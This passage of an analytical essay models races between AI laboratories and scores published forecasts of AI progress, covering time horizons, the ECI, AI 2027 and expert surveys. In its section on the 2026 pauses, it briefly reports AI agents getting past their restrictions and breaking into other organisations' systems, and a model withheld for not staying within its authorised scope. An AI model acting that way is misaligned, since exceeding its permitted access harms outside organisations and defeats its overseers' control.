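A laboratory that pays up front buys a chance at the prize, and each extra rival makes that chance smaller. With these numbers, the first rival still raises spending, because a laboratory on its own has little reason to hurry, but later rivals lower spending. A laboratory that pays as it goes compares winning now with staying in the race. Extra rivals make staying in worth less, so the laboratory has more to gain from finishing quickly.

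In both models, four laboratories reach the discovery sooner than two, with the average wait falling from 1.4 years to 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. AI laboratories pay in both of the ways the models assume, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay salaries and rent chips as they go. So even a forecaster who knew that another company was about to enter couldn't tell whether the existing ones would spend more or less.

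### Races that risk a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability $s$. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity.

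Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below $\Delta/e$. With full enmity ($e=1$) and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if the lead shrinks to 0.1, and falls to 40 per cent if the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity halves.

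According to *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams or giving them better information about their rivals can make a disaster more likely. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion about information because the two firms in their model can respond to each other over time. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster occurs, firm $i$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's.

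The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, compares with two cutoffs. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and if the hazard is below this amount, they race. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. If the hazard is above this larger amount, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, but pacing (advancing no faster than safety knowledge) is. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

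With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, both firms prefer joint pacing, which is worth 0.400 times a firm's current rate of profit, to joint racing, which is worth 0.345. But a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would get only 0.340, so if each firm expects the other to race, both do. An economist who knew every payoff and the exact risk still couldn't predict which outcome would occur.

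Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices. Joint racing is then always a possible equilibrium, and at intermediate risk firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Information therefore helps firms that can punish cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams choose their safety level only once and use the information to decide how low to set it.

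### Prizes and shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attached numbers to a race of this kind. Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows according to

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $K$ is a laboratory's installed compute, $x$ is the share it devotes to improving capabilities, and $\phi(F)$ measures how much better AI speeds up research. In the calibration, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Compute itself doubles every six months, and research at the end is ten times as productive as at the start for the same compute.

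If half of compute goes to capability research, the whole period takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tests a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all of them, while earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative hazard when every laboratory takes one month longer. If one of $N$ laboratories delays alone, it saves only $V/N$. It also loses $r$ through discounting and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ through worse odds, where $\kappa$ measures how much speed affects the odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. In equilibrium,

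$$V=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three laboratories, a monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, the right side is 8.25 per cent. A laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 0.0825. If a common rule slowed every laboratory equally, it would be worth lengthening the delay until another month cut that hazard by only 0.0025.

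| Situation in Gan's model | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, with speed half as important for the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

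These results are a weak basis for predicting the pace of AI because the speed of the baseline race is an assumption. Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three laboratories would devote 50 per cent of compute to research. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes that share an equilibrium.

The effect of extra competitors also depends on whether each one adds its own hazard. The table assumes that total hazard at a given research share doesn't change when laboratories join. If each newcomer adds to it, research shares can fall as the number of laboratories grows, though total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five laboratories.

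If laboratories published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, imitation takes months, as it did after the release of o1, so a laboratory can gain from a temporary lead.

### Laboratories that copy successful strategies

Laboratories in evolutionary race models don't calculate an equilibrium. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), *To regulate or not*, each laboratory follows a strategy and sometimes compares its payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability

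$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(f_2-f_1)}},$$

where $f_1$ is its own payoff, $f_2$ is the other's, and $b$ measures how strongly laboratories respond to the difference. Occasionally a laboratory tries a strategy at random.

Unsafe development is $s$ times as fast as safe development but carries a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out the laboratory's gains. If the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, and two safe laboratories each earn 0.5 per round, the payoffs are roughly:

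| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe laboratory | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe laboratory | $(1-p)s$ | $(1-p)s/2$ |

Laboratories are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when $p$ exceeds $1-1/s$. Imitation favours safety only when $p$ exceeds $1-1/(3s)$, the point at which safe laboratories do better in a population split equally between the two strategies. An ordinary equilibrium calculation with the same payoffs gives another threshold. If everyone else is safe, a laboratory has no reason to become unsafe once $p$ reaches $1-1/(2s)$. With $s=1.5$ the predictions are:

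| Risk of a setback | Better for the group | Equilibrium | Favoured by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Safe | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 67% to 78% | Safe | Either all safe or all unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Either all safe or all unsafe | Safe |

The two methods give different results only in the last two rows, where both outcomes are equilibria but imitation leads to only one of them. With more laboratories, imitation leads to unsafe development against the group's interest under a wider range of conditions. A distant prize narrows that range, because steady earnings along the way then matter more than finishing first, so safe strategies usually spread.

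These predictions are difficult to apply to frontier AI. The simulations use a population of 100 laboratories, while only a few companies build frontier models. The simulated laboratories also compare average payoffs that include the risk of a setback. Real laboratories see only what has happened so far, so a dangerous practice can look successful until it fails. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races, although consortia and shared safety tests could make AI development more cooperative.

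*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in such a race, played online in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The player who went furthest won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

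The planned comparison showed no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their behaviour. In an unplanned analysis, players responded to their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, though this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

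The experiment doesn't strongly favour either theory. When imitation is strong, the evolutionary model leads to the same strategies as the equilibrium calculation. The version that best fits the players' behaviour uses very weak imitation, in which a player copies a strategy that earns 10 points more only 52.5 per cent of the time. A rule of responding to a rival's last move predicted behaviour better than either careful optimisation or copying whatever paid best.

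### The pauses came before the call to coordinate

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment in its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

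OpenAI went further in late September and paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. All these pauses followed security incidents in which the companies' AI agents got past their restrictions and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems.

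Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a call to pace frontier AI development on 12 September, after the August pauses. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators working inside laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

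This order makes it unlikely that Amodei's proposal produced the August pauses, although private coordination is possible. It also counts against the simplest race models, in which a laboratory with close rivals keeps going unless they stop too. Anthropic had described that pressure itself in February, when it dropped a commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause without a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A forecaster who took that statement literally would probably have expected less restraint in August.

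A more flexible rational-choice model can explain the pauses. If an incident makes continued training look more dangerous, a laboratory may gain by stopping even if its rival doesn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard can also move firms from a situation in which they only race to one in which pacing is possible. But in this explanation, the new estimate of risk has to come from the incident. Their paper dates from late September and Gan's from November, so neither is a forecast of the August pauses.

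The pauses also resemble the behaviour of Winter and Nelson's simulated firms, which look for a new technique only when the old one performs badly. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular activities after their controls failed, then worked on better controls. This is trial and error, whereas competitors in Han and colleagues' model copy successful rivals. That model also doesn't predict when a laboratory will pause.

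The best available account is therefore that the pauses were reactions to failure, but this doesn't rule out rational choice. A laboratory that estimated risk carefully and used the same methods as its rivals should have responded to their failures as well as its own. If companies changed course only after their own incidents, that would favour trial and error. Meta's delay of its Muse model could be evidence against trial and error if rivals' failures, rather than problems in Meta's own tests, prompted the delay.

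### Pledges, dissent and a withheld model

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast the most advanced AI develops. Public statements like these could help firms move from racing to pacing when both are equilibria, because each firm needs to believe that the others will slow down before it does so itself.

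Endorsements require little of a company, however, and leading companies may benefit from limits that make it harder for others to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned about government intervention for this reason. Altman's matching pledge was about evaluators rather than speed. It resembles the reciprocal behaviour in the experiment, but it is not direct evidence that either company trained models more slowly.

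If evaluators reported new capabilities quickly, rivals would have less reason to fear a secret advance, and pacing would be easier to sustain. Reports that went only to the company and its regulator would have less effect on rivals' expectations.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, while pointing to Meta's own delay. His public position differed from Amodei's more than Meta's behaviour did.

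If Meta was behind the leaders, its dissent doesn't contradict the equilibrium model. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader may slow down while the follower races to catch up, and both pace only when they are level. A possible behavioural explanation is that Meta, like the players in the experiment who took more risks when behind, accepted more risk because it was behind. Neither explanation establishes Meta's motive.

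Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up some revenue, at least for a time. But a company can withhold a model without slowing its research, and doing so can make pacing harder because rivals know less about a model that stays inside the company.

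### Agreements without limits on speed

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development.

In Gan's model, the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from arriving early. The accord could reduce risk by encouraging more safety work, but laboratories would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

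A pledge by one company to slow its research would also achieve much less than a rule for all companies. If one of Gan's three laboratories cut its research to the coordinated level, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction only 27 per cent as large as the one under the common rule.

Evolutionary models are more favourable to voluntary promises, provided that breaking them is punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models laboratories that can either promise to work safely or openly refuse. Only those that break their promise are punished, which slows their development. Safe laboratories drop their restraint when a rival won't promise, so at intermediate risk the rival gains no advantage over them by refusing.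 When punishment is weak, some laboratories make the promise and break it.

The accord has no comparable penalty, so this model gives little reason to expect the accord alone to change behaviour. A company might still keep its promise, either to protect its reputation or to avoid stricter laws. Testing the prediction would require comparing how much compute each company devotes to safety and capability research before and after signing. Published audits wouldn't be enough if they covered only the quality of a company's controls.

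Even if an agreement did limit speed, a country could cheat by working in secret. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that both pause frontier development but keep adding chips. More chips let a secret project advance faster, so each country has less time to respond to cheating. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the leader. After two years of chip growth, it would need only 5.7 months.

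In the main example, a voluntary agreement can last 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These durations depend on assumed national payoffs, but the same mechanism would matter for companies that stop training while their data centres keep growing.

### How much the pauses slowed progress

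The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only some activities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, stopping all algorithmic progress for two weeks would leave it about 4 per cent lower than without the stop. The actual loss was probably smaller, because researchers could continue other work and use some of the idle chips for it.

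The September pause could have had a larger effect, since OpenAI set no end date and made resuming training conditional on better safeguards. The pause's length is an imperfect measure of lost progress, because OpenAI could study failures and improve its methods while training was stopped, and new chips could arrive.

Gan's capability equation gives a rough estimate of how much the extra chips matter. A laboratory that stopped capability research for the first month of the 18-month period, then returned to its usual research share, would finish only about 11 days late, because it would resume with more compute than it had when it stopped. The same halt just before the end would delay it by almost the full month, because little research would be left for the extra compute to speed up.

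## How the forecasts have scored

Gan's estimate of the cost of a halt accounts for new chips, but most published AI forecasts give only a date or a score, with little about what laboratories will spend before then. Enough of those dates have passed to compare some forecasts with what happened.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It covers the main methods forecasters use to estimate when AGI will arrive: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on compute, extrapolated trends and signals from financial markets. The compute models come closest to a rational-choice model.

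None of these methods is an explicit evolutionary model. The review alone is weak evidence that no such forecast exists, partly because language models drafted most of it under researchers' direction. But Harris, Lo and Zhao, and Cunningham and Shetty, who treat AI progress as search or selection, don't predict when particular capabilities will arrive either. An evolutionary forecast would need data that laboratories don't publish: how many experiments they run and how the results are distributed. A forecaster who thinks progress comes from trial and selection can still extend a trend, since many independent trials produce a smooth one.

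### Hindcasts of other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records than AI, so they offer a better test of trend forecasts in general. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compiles cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It then uses hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with later costs.

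Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs. In Moore's law, generalised from computer chips, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

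The two laws did almost equally well for a mathematical reason. Suppose cost falls as $e^{-at}$ while cumulative production $Q$ grows as $e^{gt}$. Eliminating $t$ gives

$$\text{cost} \propto Q^{-a/g},$$

which is Wright's law. Production of nearly every technology in the data had grown roughly exponentially, so the laws made similar forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same pattern with a different statistical method. Wright's law was only slightly better, and when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too.

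An AI forecast based on elapsed time resembles Moore's law, and one based on research effort resembles Wright's law. Wright's law did slightly better in the hindcasts, but they include few long declines in production, which are the cases that would distinguish the two laws.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large a trend forecast's errors should be. They took 53 technologies with a statistically significant fall in cost, fitted a trend to five yearly changes at a time, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In their model, each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a constant plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

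Let $m$ be the number of yearly changes in the record and $\tau$ the number of years ahead. The expected squared error, divided by the estimated variance of the yearly changes, is

$$\Xi(\tau)=\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which would make the forecast uncertain even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from estimating the trend from a short record, and it is the larger term when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks.

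The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than the trend forecasts.

Errors grow quickly in forecasts made from a short AI series. Suppose a capability measure has risen 3.2-fold a year for six years, roughly as METR's time horizon did from 2019 to 2025, and the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor has a standard deviation of 0.5. The 0.5 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, and one of their fitted curves gives 0.56 at this speed, though no technology in their data improved so fast. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast would be too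 high or too low.

| Years ahead | Record of 6 yearly changes | Record of 20 yearly changes | Record of 6, allowing for runs of good and bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 12 |

The formula behind the last column is only approximate for such a short record. When growth is fast, it is easier to forecast when a level will be reached than what the level will be on a given date. At 3.2-fold growth a year, for example, a sevenfold error five years ahead amounts to getting the date wrong by about 20 months.

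Testing more models from the same six years would do little to improve the forecast. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last observations, so observations in between help measure the noise but not the trend.

### The time-horizon trend

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated the length of tasks that AI could complete. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, they would reach one month of working time after about eight more doublings, around September 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. METR called the extrapolation naive and warned that the date depended much more on the doubling time than on the starting point.

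AI time horizons have so far grown faster than the trend of doubling every 218 days predicted. The trend predicted a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for January 2026, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, five months early. It predicted a 12-hour horizon for June 2027, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, 16 months before the forecast date. The second comparison is rougher because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime.

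The error came from the slope, as METR's warning implied. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction that March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach one month in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in May 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in May 2028 at the old rate of 218 days.

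METR may be unable to tell when AI systems reach the one-month milestone. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. One month of work is about 167 hours, roughly ten times that limit.

The ceiling also makes it hard to tell whether growth has changed. A logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, looks almost exponential early on. METR therefore fits an exponential and sees no sign yet of a slowdown, but it would not see one with measurements that can't distinguish 20 hours from 40.

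There is also a dispute about what the horizon measures. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that time is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. The essay adds that METR's clearly scored tasks suit AI systems unusually well. METR itself found that performance drops sharply when people judge the work as a whole.

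One reply to the essay compares the horizon to a scaling law, which can predict well without a theory of why it works. METR's finding of similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, supports this reply. But even if the trend is reliable, a forecast of when AI will automate research needs a separate estimate of the horizon required, and no past data exist to test that estimate.

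### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is not capped at a fixed task length, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score would reach 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, so the projection was low by about a month of progress.

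A forecast from an earlier date would have done much worse. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the rate before April 2024 was about 8 points a year. Extending that rate to September 2026 gives about 153, which is below the actual score by nearly a year's progress at the later rate. Extending a steady trend therefore predicted AI capabilities well while the rate held, but it didn't predict the change in 2024. Reasoning models arrived later that year and may explain some of the change, though their effect on ECI scores can't be separated from that of extra compute.

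### Compute models and AI 2027

Early compute models made predictions too distant to score, but some of their inputs can already be tested. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford the training run. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

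Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. Over five years, Cotra's assumption implies a three- to sixfold saving in compute, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies about a 140-fold saving, or 18-fold at the slow end of their confidence interval. The error made Cotra's forecast too late, other things being equal, but it was much smaller than her uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI requires.

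Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added how automation feeds back into investment and research. His central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. This estimate cannot be scored yet because nobody has established when AI reached, or will reach, the 20 per cent threshold.

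*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, is easier to check because it gives numbers for nearer dates. In the scenario, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
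| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | 18 billion dollars | About 20 billion |
| Leading company valued at 500 billion dollars | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Growth in METR's 80% time horizon | A central path from the group's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

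Overall, the group judged that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. Across all the individual predictions, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The time-horizon result is ambiguous because a graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error. Measured against the path on that graph, progress ran at only 66 per cent of the predicted pace.

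By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had also removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of acceleration.

One prediction for the end of 2026 has already come true. The scenario gave the leading company annual revenue of 55 billion dollars by then, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion by the end of July. The scenario also valued the leading company at 2.5 trillion dollars. In late September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters.

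Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) extended trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency to forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. A forecaster who looks mainly at what the leader can afford may overlook how cheaply others can copy the leader, and copying is central to an evolutionary model.

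### Expert judgement

The best-documented test of how well people forecast near-term AI is an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with year-end results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
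| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 4.7 billion dollars | 16 billion | 30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On Cybench, it was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters focused on how hard the test was instead of extending the recent trend in scores. Others expected labs to avoid reporting high scores that might alarm regulators.

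The worst error was in revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The starting value, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date, but correcting it explains only part of the gap. Even at the faster growth rates that forecasters commonly assumed, the corrected figure would have grown to about 19 billion dollars. The median forecaster also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

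Most participants were early in their careers and unusually confident that powerful AI was near. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. One year of benchmark results is therefore a poor test of long-range forecasts, because people who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about what they mean.

Other groups appear to have been less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated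 progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took six to 18 months.

A delay from six months to 18 is a threefold error in time, though Todd regards the leaders' error as small. Leaders also know about unreleased models, so their accuracy over a few months may come more from private information than from a good theory of progress. Todd judges his own March 2025 forecasts to have been too slow, so he is less likely to have chosen the comparisons to flatter himself.

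A count of successes is less informative than these comparisons. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and claims 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasts did not include probabilities, so the 48 per cent success rate could reflect good judgement about hard questions or poor judgement about easy ones.

### What revisions reveal about long-range forecasts

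Forecasts of AGI can't be scored against outcomes yet, but their revisions give some evidence of how good they are. If forecasters use everything they know, they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that they adjust too slowly to new information.

Sarma and colleagues report that in a single year, the median date AI researchers gave in a large survey for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts from prediction markets and compute models also moved earlier. The people making these forecasts read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

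The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using the AI for coding.

Expert opinion can also remain wrong for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Researchers who underestimated AI in 2025 may have been slow to notice a new trend, or they may underestimate it again.

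### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

An investment model can answer a question that a trend in time cannot, namely what would happen if laboratories bought fewer chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* connects METR's horizon to training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In a simplified version of the argument, the horizon grows at the rate

$$g_H=a(g_C+g_A),$$

where $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of compute and efficiency, and $a$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to them. If compute is the only input to research, then $g_A=rg_C$ in steady growth, where $r$ is the return to research. It follows that

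$$g_H=a(1+r)g_C,$$

so growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold. Its logarithm would then grow half as fast, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. If the slowdown had begun when Opus 4.6 came out with a 12-hour horizon, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in August 2028 instead of May 2027.

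When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its future compute, they found that AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Their model excludes self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, so the estimate applies only if AI can't greatly speed up research without more chips.

Recent data don't fit the assumption of proportional growth well. The horizon grew much faster after 2024 than before, so under that assumption compute should have grown faster too. Yet in early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The group stressed that this estimate was extremely uncertain, and total spending on compute had continued to rise. Reinforcement learning may also have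 raised $a$, so that the same compute produced a longer horizon. If $a$ can change that much, the forecast of a slowdown is less certain than the formula implies.

Scoring the forecast properly would require a slowdown long enough to affect several generations of models, and the pauses of 2026 were too short or too recent. Chinese laboratories may offer a substitute, since export controls limit their access to chips and METR has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. If horizons follow each laboratory's own compute, theirs should grow more slowly. But a laboratory that copies the leaders' methods could keep up with less compute, and the comparison would have to allow for that.

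A forecast that depends on a condition can be hard to refute. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If its milestones arrive late after further pauses, critics won't know whether the technical forecast was wrong or its condition failed. Adding a probability that the condition holds would make the forecast easier to score.

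### Choosing between models under deep uncertainty

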